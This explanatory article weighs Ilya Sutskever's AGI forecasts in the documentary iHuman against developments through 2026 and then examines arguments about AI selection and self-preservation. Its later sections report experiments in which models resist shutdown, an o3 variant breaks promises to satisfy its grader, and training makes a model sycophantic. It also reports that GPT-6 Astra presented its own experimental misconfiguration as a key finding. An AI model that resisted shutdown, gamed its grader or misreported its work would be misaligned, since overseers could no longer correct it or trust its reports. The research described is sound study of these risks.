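# Ilya Sutskever's forecasts of AGI's impact in the documentary iHuman (2019)

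## What is iHuman, and how was it received?

*iHuman* is a Norwegian documentary about artificial intelligence and the people who control it. It was directed by Tonje Hessen Schei and premiered in November 2019. In the 99-minute film, researchers, lawyers and journalists describe what companies, police forces and armies already do with AI. A few, including Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, also discuss what may happen once machines outdo people at everything. The interviews date from 2016 to 2019. In November 2023, The Guardian published a short film about Sutskever alone, "Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world", which draws on the same recordings. A line quoted from "the documentary" may therefore come from either film or both.

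### The film and its maker

Schei has made independent documentaries since 1996. The Norwegian Film Institute, in *iHuman will have its World Premiere at IDFA*, described her as best known for *Drone* (2014), an investigation of the CIA's secret drone war that won the Amanda, Norway's national film award. She had earlier made *Play Again* (2010), about children and digital media. *iHuman* returns to both subjects, addressing drone warfare in passages on Project Maven, Google's disputed work for the Pentagon on AI for military drones.

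Most of the film concerns technology that already existed in 2019. The Norwegian paper Ny Tid describes scenes on the Uyghurs of western China, who live with face scanners and constant surveillance. Other scenes cover software that infers sexual preference or political leaning from a photograph, and crime-prediction systems trained on records of biased policing. The mathematician Silvija Seres warns that whoever controls what people read also controls what they think. Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, asks what the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele would have done with facial recognition. Between the interviews, Schei shows a shape-shifting, computer-animated structure by Theodor Groeneboom that represents AI and grows more autonomous as the film goes on.

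The British Council's *iHuman* page lists three principal interviewees: Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Michal Kosinski. Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whom the film's publicity calls "the father of AI". Kosinski is a psychologist whose research supposedly influenced Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to target voters. The large supporting cast includes the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the journalist Kara Swisher and the human rights lawyer Philip Alston.

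Schmidhuber and Sutskever talk the most about machines that surpass people. Schei films Schmidhuber high in the Alps with a child-sized robot, and Schmidhuber describes himself as a stepping stone in the universe's evolution towards something greater. Sutskever appears at home, walking on a treadmill while he works at a computer. He also expects machines to overtake us, but he emphasizes the need to get the first ones right. Sutskever was not the film's selling point in 2019. IDFA's *iHuman*, the festival page for the premiere, names Schmidhuber, Swisher and Alston but not him, and the cast list on the Göteborg Film Festival's *iHuman* page names only Kosinski, Schmidhuber and the graphics researcher Hao Li.

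### Sutskever, OpenAI and the terms of the debate

Sutskever was already well known among AI researchers for his work on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data by adjusting many numbers, rather than following rules written by hand. In 2012 he helped build AlexNet, an image-recognition network that many in the field credit with starting the deep learning boom. Geoffrey Hinton, his doctoral supervisor and co-author, has called him the main impetus behind AlexNet, according to the host's introduction in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). Google bought their small company in 2013, and Sutskever worked in its Google Brain group until he left in 2015 for the newly formed OpenAI. STVP's *Inside OpenAI*, the page for the same Stanford talk, describes OpenAI's aim as building artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity.

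Some coverage of the film wrongly described OpenAI as Elon Musk's company. Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* (2019) introduced Sutskever as chief scientist at "Elon Musk's OpenAI", and the reviewer for Take One Cinema called it Musk's research company. These descriptions make Sutskever sound like Musk's employee, but he was a co-founder of OpenAI. It began as a non-profit, which nobody owned, and Musk left its board in February 2018, well before the premiere. Musk did have a key role in founding OpenAI and recruiting Sutskever, according to Mollman (2023) in *Fortune*, who also reports that the contest over Sutskever did much to end Musk's friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page.

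In the film, Sutskever describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a computer system that can do any job or task a human does, only better. Kempler's *iHuman Review* gives the more common definition, a machine able to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can, which requires only that the machine match humans. Because Sutskever's definition requires the machine to outperform them, it is close to what researchers call superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. So it is not surprising that Carsten Knox, in Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020), came away with the idea that AGI would be a thousand times as smart as a person.

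The remaining term is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals agree with what people want or with what is good for them. Taylor (2020), in *iHuman*, a review for the website Filmuforia, came near to a definition without using the word: Sutskever, Taylor wrote, was working on how computers could stretch our problem-solving abilities while sharing our goals. (The same review calls him a "psychographic specialist", which fits Kosinski a good deal better.)

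### Release and awards

The film premiered on 23 November 2019 at the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam (IDFA), the largest documentary festival. Cinephil's *iHUMAN*, the sales agent's page for the film, quotes *Variety* as saying that a 10 a.m. screening that Sunday drew more than 700 people. The whistleblower Edward Snowden joined Schei by Skype after a screening the same day. Little of their conversation concerned AGI, as reported in Business Doc Europe's *From Moscow to Amsterdam for AI* (2019). Snowden talked about phones that broadcast their owners' movements and contacts, and about the near-glee of the data scientists in the film. Ben Wizner, a human rights lawyer who appears in the film, said he worried less about computers becoming as smart as people than about people becoming as stupid as computers.

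In 2020 *iHuman* screened at about twenty festivals, including Göteborg, Thessaloniki, Zagreb and Tromsø. Some screenings moved online because of the pandemic. CPH:DOX in Copenhagen showed the film on its public viewing platform, as Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. iHuman* (2020) notes, and Hot Docs in Toronto included it in an online edition. The film won the prize for best Norwegian documentary at the HUMAN documentary festival in Oslo. The American distributor's page, ROCO Films' *iHuman*, lists this as an audience award, but Cinephil, which sold the film in the rest of the world except Norway, lists it as the Norwegian documentary prize. The film opened in independent British cinemas on 10 December 2020 for an eight-week run.

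*iHuman* was also one of 238 documentaries eligible for the 93rd Academy Awards. Members of the Academy's documentary branch chose a shortlist of fifteen, which the Academy published in *93rd Oscars® Shortlists in Nine Award Categories Announced*. *iHuman* was not on it, so it could not be nominated.

### What Schei made of her interviewees

At the premiere, a journalist from Business Doc Europe asked Schei who was more deluded, the millions who assume that humans will stay in charge or the scientists who say they will not. Schei sided with the scientists, saying, "I don't look at the people we follow in iHuman as delusional." After close to five years inside the industry, she believed that AI would "very soon" be as smart as people or smarter. She cited the speed of progress she had watched and the growing supply of computing power and data.

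The film-maker's judgment deserves some weight because few outsiders had spent as long with the people building AI. Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei* mentions access to AI pioneers in the United States, Europe and China. But she had learned most of what she knew about the pace of AI from the people building it, so her judgment cannot count as an independent check on their forecasts. She was worried by the attitude she found in the industry, that everything is possible.

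Schei's own fears were mostly about power. She said that a very few young and extremely rich white men were making decisions for everyone, and that many of them had spent most of their lives in front of screens and had a narrow view of the world. In her view, they were also caught up in a contest between the United States and China in which ethics came second. Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for the pressure on rival developers to spend less time on safety to be first. Schei thought AI had great promise, for example in finding cures for cancer, but that most of the money in it was going into "spying, brainwashing and killing". She wanted society to hold off using it until the main problems were solved.

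### The reviews

Critics agreed most about the film's access to its interviewees and its look. Cath Clarke of *The Guardian* gave it three stars out of five on 8 December 2020 and called the range and calibre of the interviews Schei's "real coup", as quoted on Rotten Tomatoes. Taylor gave it four stars on 6 December and named Sutskever as one of its most helpful and persuasive speakers. Knox found it sluggish but gorgeous. Vincent Schilling of *Indian Country Today* gave it the highest mark, 9.2 out of 10, in July 2020 and wrote of never looking at a phone or a security camera the same way again.

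The most common complaint was that informed viewers would learn little. Knox, who saw the film at a Nova Scotia festival in September 2020, already knew about half of it and doubted that it revealed more than a good magazine article would. Take One Cinema's reviewer also thought it would offer little new to anyone who had kept up with other documentaries on data mining, but liked how neatly Schei had tied the material together and singled out Sutskever's comparison of our future with that of animals. Ferrell (2020), in *iHUMAN*, gave the film three and a half out of five and found some sections superficial because Schei had taken on so much in the running time. Both criticisms can be fair, because a film that goes from Cambridge Analytica to the end of human supremacy in an hour and a half has to cover familiar ground quickly and has little time left for anything new.

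iHuman could disappoint viewers who wanted to learn about AGI. One wrote on Rotten Tomatoes in February 2022 that anybody hoping for a documentary on the pursuit of AGI had "found the wrong documentary", and complained about the ominous music and politics.

Other reviewers found the film unbalanced. The unsigned review at Cinemabang called it one-sided, with one person after another predicting something out of *The Terminator*, and took the closing caption, which says that Google and Facebook refused to comment, as confirmation. This seems too harsh, because Schmidhuber is an AI enthusiast and Sutskever was building the technology, so neither was an opponent of AI. But hardly anyone in the film seems to have doubted that machines would overtake people. Ny Tid's reviewer noted that several interviewees repeat that nobody can stop the development of AI, and called this a dangerous half-truth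 that Schei should have challenged more actively, because a future that everyone treats as settled tends to come about. One Room With A View's review of 18 December 2020 recommended the film as a primer but expressed disappointment that it had no call to action. Jane Douglas-Jones of 500 Days of Film disagreed and saw a glimmer of hope in regulation and international governance.

All of this rests on a small number of reviews, many of them from small film websites. Rotten Tomatoes lists only five critics' reviews and counts three as favourable, so a sixth would move the film's 60% score to 50% or 67%. One of the five, Calum Cooper's three-out-of-five review, dates from July 2024, after ChatGPT had changed how any viewer would approach the subject. The review in the trade paper Screen Daily sums up the film as "wide-ranging", a description almost every other critic would have accepted. Few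 critics tried to judge whether the forecasts were sound, and Knox suggested meeting again in 10 or 20 years to find out.

### The 2023 short

The Guardian published the film "Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world" on 2 November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sutskever, whom the festival programmes had passed over, was now famous enough to be the sole subject of a film. On 17 November, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In another *Fortune* article the next day, Mollman (2023) described attention turning to Sutskever as a central figure in the affair who generally avoided the media.

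Within days of the dismissal, David Varga, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, posted a transcript of the short, which was already online. He reported that the video had 221,000 views so far. That total combines views from the first two weeks with views prompted by the news, so it is unclear how many the crisis added. Varga had thought the video extremely well made when it appeared but had not considered reposting it. After the dismissal, he recommended it for its insight into Sutskever's thoughts on AGI and safety, and as a guide to how the general public might see him.

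The footage may have been an adequate guide to the public's impression, but it was a weaker guide to Sutskever's thinking in the week of the dismissal, since he had given the interviews between four and seven years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. His long interview with *MIT Technology Review* the month before the dismissal was a more recent source for his views.

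## What did Sutskever forecast, and how do the forecasts stand?

Sutskever made six forecasts on camera about what AI would become and what it would do to the world. All six are in both the 2019 feature and the 2023 short, mostly in the same words:

1. People will see "dramatically more intelligent systems", which are highly likely to have a "completely astronomical impact on society".
2. AI will solve "all the problems that we have today", including employment, disease and poverty.
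3. AI will also create new problems. Fake news will become "a million times worse" and cyberattacks "much more extreme". There will be "totally automated AI weapons", and AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".
4. Computers for neural networks will become "maybe 100,000 times faster in a small number of years".
5. The very first AGIs will be huge data centres full of specialised processors, using about 10 million homes' worth of energy.
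6. Solar panels and data centres will "pretty likely" cover the entire surface of the Earth.

Only the more intelligent systems come with a date, and only in the 2019 feature: "in 10 or 15 years from now".

### What the two transcripts contain

This wording comes from two transcripts, one of the feature, published by Piroddi in *iHuman (2019)*, and one of the short, published by Varga. Most of the differences between them are trivial. In the feature, fake news gets "a thousand, a million times worse", and in the short it gets a million times worse. The feature's transcript also has "multiple kings" racing to build AGI where the short's has "multiple teams". That is surely a mishearing, so other individual words may be wrong too.

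The missing date, "in 10 or 15 years from now", matters more. Either The Guardian's editors cut it or it was left out of Varga's transcript, and only the soundtrack can show which. An editor would have had good reason to cut it, because someone watching in November 2023 would have taken it to mean 2033 to 2038. Counted from the interviews, which took place from 2016 to 2019, it means 2026 to 2034.

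The short has one passage on timing that the feature's transcript lacks. Sutskever says AGI may happen pretty soon or may take much longer, but that the probability of it coming soon is "high enough that we should take it seriously". He does not quantify that probability.

The feature's transcript does not name its speakers, and some of its boldest lines are missing from the short, which makes them harder to attribute to Sutskever. One speaker asks the viewer to imagine their smartest friend with a thousand equally smart friends, running a thousand times faster than real time, so that they do three years of thinking in a day. The transcript also includes predictions that AGI will be bigger than electricity, nuclear power and the internet combined, that it will make humans obsolete, and that humans "will no longer be economically useful for nearly any task".

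Sutskever may well have said some of this. The line about economic usefulness comes just after his forecast about 10 million homes, with little in between except someone ordering food. But Schmidhuber, Tegmark and others discuss AGI in the same film, and Schei cuts between them.

The only outside support for attributing these lines to Sutskever is Knox's review for Halifax Bloggers, and it is weak. The review credits him with predicting a new life form, a thousand times as smart and efficient as a human, that will make us obsolete and be God. But Knox was paraphrasing, and a thousand fast friends are not the same as one machine a thousand times as smart. Knox may also have merged several speakers, since the feature's remark about having "basically built a God" comes in its opening minutes, long before the passage on AGI. Without better evidence, these lines should not count as Sutskever's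 forecasts.

### How bold he was for his time

The short's cautious passage about AGI closely matches what Sutskever was telling other researchers in 2018. At the AI Frontiers Conference on 9 November that year, he said OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility", according to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018).

Sutskever based his case on deep learning's record of overcoming barriers thought to be insurmountable. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. Machine translation had improved steadily, and programs were beating professionals at Go and the video game Dota 2. The computing power used to train neural networks had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years. Sutskever did not guarantee that this progress would lead to AGI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist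 at New York University, called deep learning "one tool among many" and thought it unlikely to lead to AGI on its own.

Sutskever was vaguer about dates. On the podcast Voices in AI (2019), he said that computers would eventually be at least as smart as humans in every way, but that the date was unknown and might be tens of years off. The "10 or 15 years" in the feature was a forecast of dramatically more intelligent systems, a much easier target, so it should not be read as his date for AGI.

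Other researchers were more conservative, though perhaps less so than it seems. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in mid-2016. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is very close to Sutskever's definition of AGI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine, or by 2025. A second survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), sent out in late 2019, put the 50% point at 2060, so opinion had barely moved while Schei was filming. But anyone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years already considers near-term AGI a serious possibility, and Sutskever differed from his colleagues mostly in saying so on stage.

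The survey's estimates also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the automation of every occupation, which is logically much the same question, the estimated time until a 50% chance was 122 years instead of 45.

### More intelligent systems

Sutskever's forecast about intelligence came true at the early end of his window. The best evidence is in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to take about 43 years to routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals.

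On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs and made sure that it proved the right statement (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

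Alpöge guided the search, so this proof was not autonomous in the survey's sense. OpenAI's release of 706 significant results at once in October, which Williams also describes, comes closer to "routinely". Even forecasters with recent information were too slow. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had given a 10% probability to the solution of another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. (These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI had solved one in September.)

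When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" seems the better word, because tests on ordinary work show that current models fall short of Sutskever's definition.

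The research group Epoch AI ran such a test on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that a human employee's work would have to satisfy. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, some of them newer, met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

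### Astronomical impact, and the problems AI would solve

AI's impact on society in 2026 has probably been astronomical for mathematicians, but it has not been for most other workers. Hong and colleagues offer a good explanation. Work that meets 65% of the standard still fails, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. On this view, AI has little effect on a given task until a model meets the standard, and then the effect arrives all at once. This has already happened at Epoch with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and which Epoch now partly automates. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February and found that AI failed every task, but he expects a different result by the end of the decade. That would be within the period of Sutskever's forecast, which runs until 2034.

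AI has not solved employment, disease or poverty, but Sutskever gave no date, so he could still be right. His forecast about employment is hard to interpret. He lists it with disease and poverty as a problem that AI will solve, which suggests work for everybody, yet employers would have little reason to hire people if a machine did every job better. Perhaps he meant that people would no longer need jobs, which would be a solution only if they had some other income. In both films he asks who will benefit and who will not.

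### The problems AI would create

Sutskever's warnings about fake news and weapons were fairly safe predictions because they extended trends that the film documented. By 2019, an OpenAI program was already writing credible stories, according to news clips in the film, and Hao Li was showing how to make people appear to say things on video that they had never said. Another speaker says of fully autonomous weapons, "We're very close", because an army with the hardware in place would only have to flip a switch.

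The size of the predicted increases is harder to judge. "A million times worse" has no unit. It could refer to the number of false stories, the number of people who believe them or the harm they do, and these could change in different directions. Cyberattacks are easier to count, and AI has the skills to make them worse. Mowshowitz describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as Anthropic's most capable public model for cybersecurity engineering, and a system that finds flaws for defenders could also find them for attackers. But a model's skill at finding flaws doesn't show how many attacks occur or how severe they are.

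The forecast about dictatorships is the most original of the group and the least testable. Sutskever said only that AI has the potential to create regimes that never fall, so the collapse of one dictatorship that used AI would not refute him. The forecast can't be confirmed either, because no regime can be observed forever.

### Computers 100,000 times faster

The "speed of computers" for neural networks can mean at least three things, and the forecast fares very differently under each.

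Taken literally, the forecast refers to chips, and it was wrong. Nvidia rated its V100 chip of 2017 at about 125 trillion half-precision operations per second and its B200 of 2024 at about 2,250 trillion, an 18-fold gain in seven years. Counting the B200's much less precise four-bit arithmetic gives a 72-fold gain, which is still more than a thousand times short of the forecast.

It could also refer to whole machines, since developers can buy more chips as well as better ones. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics processors. SpaceX's Colossus campus in Memphis has 670,000 AI chips, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in Heffernan's *Musk and Colossus* (2026). That is 67 times as many, and if every chip were also 18 times as fast, the machine would be about 1,200 times as powerful. Comparing it with one of the smaller clusters of 2016 would give a much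 larger number.

The most generous reading is training compute, the number of operations that go into training one model. Developers can increase it by using faster chips, more of them, and longer training runs. Sutskever may have had this in mind, because he had presented the same quantity at the 2018 conference. Growth of 300,000-fold in six years is about eightfold a year, and at that pace another 100,000-fold takes five and a half years. *The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that growth has since slowed to about fivefold a year, at which rate the same increase takes just over seven years. Seven years from the interviews ends between 2023 and 2026. So the forecast roughly holds for the trend in training compute, although the ratio between any two models depends heavily on which two are compared.

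### Ten million homes

The energy forecast is the easiest to check. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so 10 million of them use 105 terawatt-hours. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, this is a constant 12 gigawatts. All the world's data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April 2026 from International Energy Agency figures. Sutskever was therefore imagining a single AI system that would use more than a fifth as much electricity as all of them. (With homes that use a third as much electricity, as many European ones do, the figure falls to 4 gigawatts.)

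No data center comes close to this forecast yet. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has computing equipment that can draw 1,246 megawatts, compared with 1,037 at Amazon's New Carlisle campus and 824 at OpenAI's Abilene site, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news item from December 2026. Running constantly at that level, Colossus 2 would use as much electricity as about a million American homes, a tenth of Sutskever's figure.

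Elon Musk says the site's capacity will double within about 30 days. He has also announced a grid connection of almost another gigawatt, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, which would supply it, has not confirmed the amount or a date, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

Plans for the next few years come much closer to Sutskever's estimate. SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts for a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk has named Colossus 3. The county has not approved it, and Arizona's attorney general has asked for a delay, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). Heffernan expects the leading AI system to need 9 gigawatts by 2030. If the first AGI appears in the early 2030s and needs the largest data centre of the time, Sutskever's estimate could be about right.

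The weaker part of the forecast is the idea that an AGI would be a data centre. Companies now train a model in a large data centre and then run many copies of it at once, each on a small share of the chips. If one of today's models qualified as AGI, a single copy would need far less than 12 gigawatts.

### Solar panels from coast to coast

Data centres would have to use about 370,000 times as much electricity as they did in 2025 for the solar panels powering them to cover the Earth. A square metre of solar panel yields roughly 40 watts, averaged over day and night. At that rate, the world's data centres in 2025 would need about 1,400 square kilometres of panels, a little less than the area of Greater London, while the Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres.

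Sutskever gave no date, so the present scale does not refute him. But developers are mostly not choosing solar power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that they plan 177 gigawatts of gas plants dedicated to data centres, and that renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from current proposals for dedicated power by 2032. People may also object long before the land runs out. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area.

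Sam Altman later talked on a podcast about the same future, with data centres covering the Earth. Daily Grail's *Future Slop* responded with dismay. Altman's agreement adds little evidence for the forecast, though, because two people who ran the same company can easily share an idea.

| Forecast | Date given | Measurable? | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically more intelligent systems | 2026–2034, in the 2019 feature only | Roughly | Correct, at the early end of the window |
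| Astronomical impact on society | Same | No agreed measure | Very large in mathematics, much smaller in ordinary work |
| AI solves employment, disease and poverty | None | Yes, though "employment" is ambiguous | Has not happened |
| Much worse fake news and cyberattacks | None | Direction yes, "a million times" no | AI has the skills; the size of the effect is unclear |
| Automated weapons | None | Yes | A speaker in the feature already thought them very close in 2019 |
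| Infinitely stable dictatorships | None | No | Untestable |
| Computers 100,000 times faster | "A small number of years" | Yes, once "speed" has a definition | Wrong for chips, roughly right for the trend in training compute |
| First AGIs use 10 million homes' worth of energy | None | Yes | The largest site uses about a tenth of that |
| Solar panels and data centres cover the Earth | None | Yes | Nowhere near |

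## Why did he think the first AGIs' beliefs and desires would matter?

"The beliefs and desires of the first AGIs will be extremely important," Sutskever says in both films, and so people must programme them correctly. He gives his reasons in short pieces, and the editors chose their order. Put together, they make one argument:

1. People will create "completely autonomous beings with their own goals".
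2. These beings will become much smarter than humans, and very powerful.
3. Unless people programme them correctly, natural selection will favour the systems that put their own survival above all else.
4. An AGI would not need to hate us to harm us. People love animals, yet they build highways without asking them.
5. Developers in an arms race will have less time to make an AGI that cares deeply for humans, and development will come like an avalanche.

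Sutskever concludes that the first AGIs' goals matter greatly and that several countries should build AGI together. Every step of his argument appears in both the 2019 feature and the 2023 short. Business Doc Europe quoted the line about natural selection as early as 2019, adding two words to correct the grammar.

### Goals of their own, and the power to pursue them

AI agents already work with little supervision. OpenAI ran about 10,000 of them at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to company figures cited in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). But people chose the problem, and having "their own goals" must mean more than choosing the method. Sutskever says only that we "will be able to" create beings with such goals. Few companies would want to sell a product that ignored its customers, so his premise is more plausible if an AGI could acquire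 its own goals by accident during training.

Intelligence also doesn't guarantee power, since people could cut off a data centre's electricity. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety describes how people might give that power away. He imagines staff who check an AI's work carefully, stop after months without a mistake, and then give it vague goals, a bank account and the right to hire and fire. In this fictional scenario, companies that hold back lose to rivals that don't. People could notice this and reverse it, but Hendrycks expects that to become harder once AI is embedded in power grids and financial systems.

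### What would do the selecting?

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. They will vary because armies, companies and private users will want different systems. Ten thousand copies of one model would vary very little. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and training methods. Some systems will spread faster than others because people copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

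All this makes AI selfish only if selfish systems spread faster. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better for its owner, and competitors will copy it. "Selfish" here means behaving in a way that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything, as a liver fluke does. This definition fits Sutskever's remark, in both films, that AGI is not going to "actively hate humans".

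The best reply is that people do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. Wolves compete to survive, but breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and they choose friendly, obedient ones. According to the Foresight Institute's talk summary *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry thinks even a fierce race between developers is unlikely to produce power-hungry AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic. On that account, the danger is that AI will make users' unrealistic beliefs more extreme by agreeing with them.

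The reply is a good answer to the idea that today's systems will evolve a survival instinct, but a weaker one to Hendrycks's example of a lawbreaking agent, which obeys its owner perfectly and is bad for everyone else. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see, and Hendrycks points out that an AI may spread because it seems useful, even if it isn't.

Domestication also depends on the breeder staying in charge. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers what happens as AIs design more of their successors. At first, humans will decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. If humans hand over that decision, the comparison with dogs no longer holds. Sutskever's claim is much stronger for AIs that humans no longer select, and in both films he limits the highway comparison to AGIs that are "truly autonomous and operating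 on their own behalf".

Even then, selection might not favour purely selfish behaviour. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, behaviour that benefits humans can hedge against risks that would hit many AI systems at once, and selection then favours a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. Under other conditions, it favours no alignment at all. The outcome of "natural selection" therefore depends on details of the environment that Sutskever does not give.

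### Traits that nobody selected

Breeders also get traits they did not select for. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a model more likely to give answers that a grader scores highly.

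They showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population, also describes this kind of training:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

T is the average level of some trait across the model's answers, and s is how strongly a particular answer shows it. The weight ω is the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. When the answers that become more likely also tend to show the trait, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads, even if the grader ignores it. The last term averages the changes in the trait score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

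Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training question came with a hint from the user, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. It did not do so when the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is well worth following, so rewarding only correct answers still made the model sycophantic. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

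This is the most convincing way to defend the claim about natural selection. Self-protection could spread among AIs without anyone wanting it, if answers that showed it also tended to earn high scores. But the experiment was about sycophancy, and self-protection may not spread in the same way.

### Do current models try to survive?

An experiment that Palisade Research first reported in 2025 seemed to show that they do. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the full version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

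When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which order to obey. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure:

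| What they told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; a shutdown notice then appears | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting. An AI with a strong survival drive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, but Gemini did not resist at all. Its written reasoning often suggested that the shutdown notice might be part of a puzzle, so it may not have believed the threat.

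A commenter on the post argued that DeepMind had missed the point: the models had worked out that they could not finish the task if they were switched off, and a smarter system could apply the same reasoning to almost any goal. This is instrumental convergence, which Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." One of the DeepMind researchers replied that wanting to finish one assigned task is different from a general habit of self-preservation, and that the narrower explanation fits all the results. That seems right for this experiment, and Palisade's side has also said that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task.

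Instrumental convergence would support Sutskever's conclusion without relying on evolution. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry considers it the weaker argument, because selection is proven to produce selfish creatures, while instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked. Thorstad adds that an AI may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and that staying switched on could serve one goal and defeat another.

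The shutdown tests are also limited as evidence about Sutskever's claim. He was predicting what would happen if developers failed to programme the systems correctly, but the tests used finished products that developers had trained to follow instructions. Models without safety training are a fairer test of his prediction.

### Seeking reward instead

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. These taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught another the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking a promise.

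A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on matters as trivial as whether to use double quotes, although the trend varied by test.

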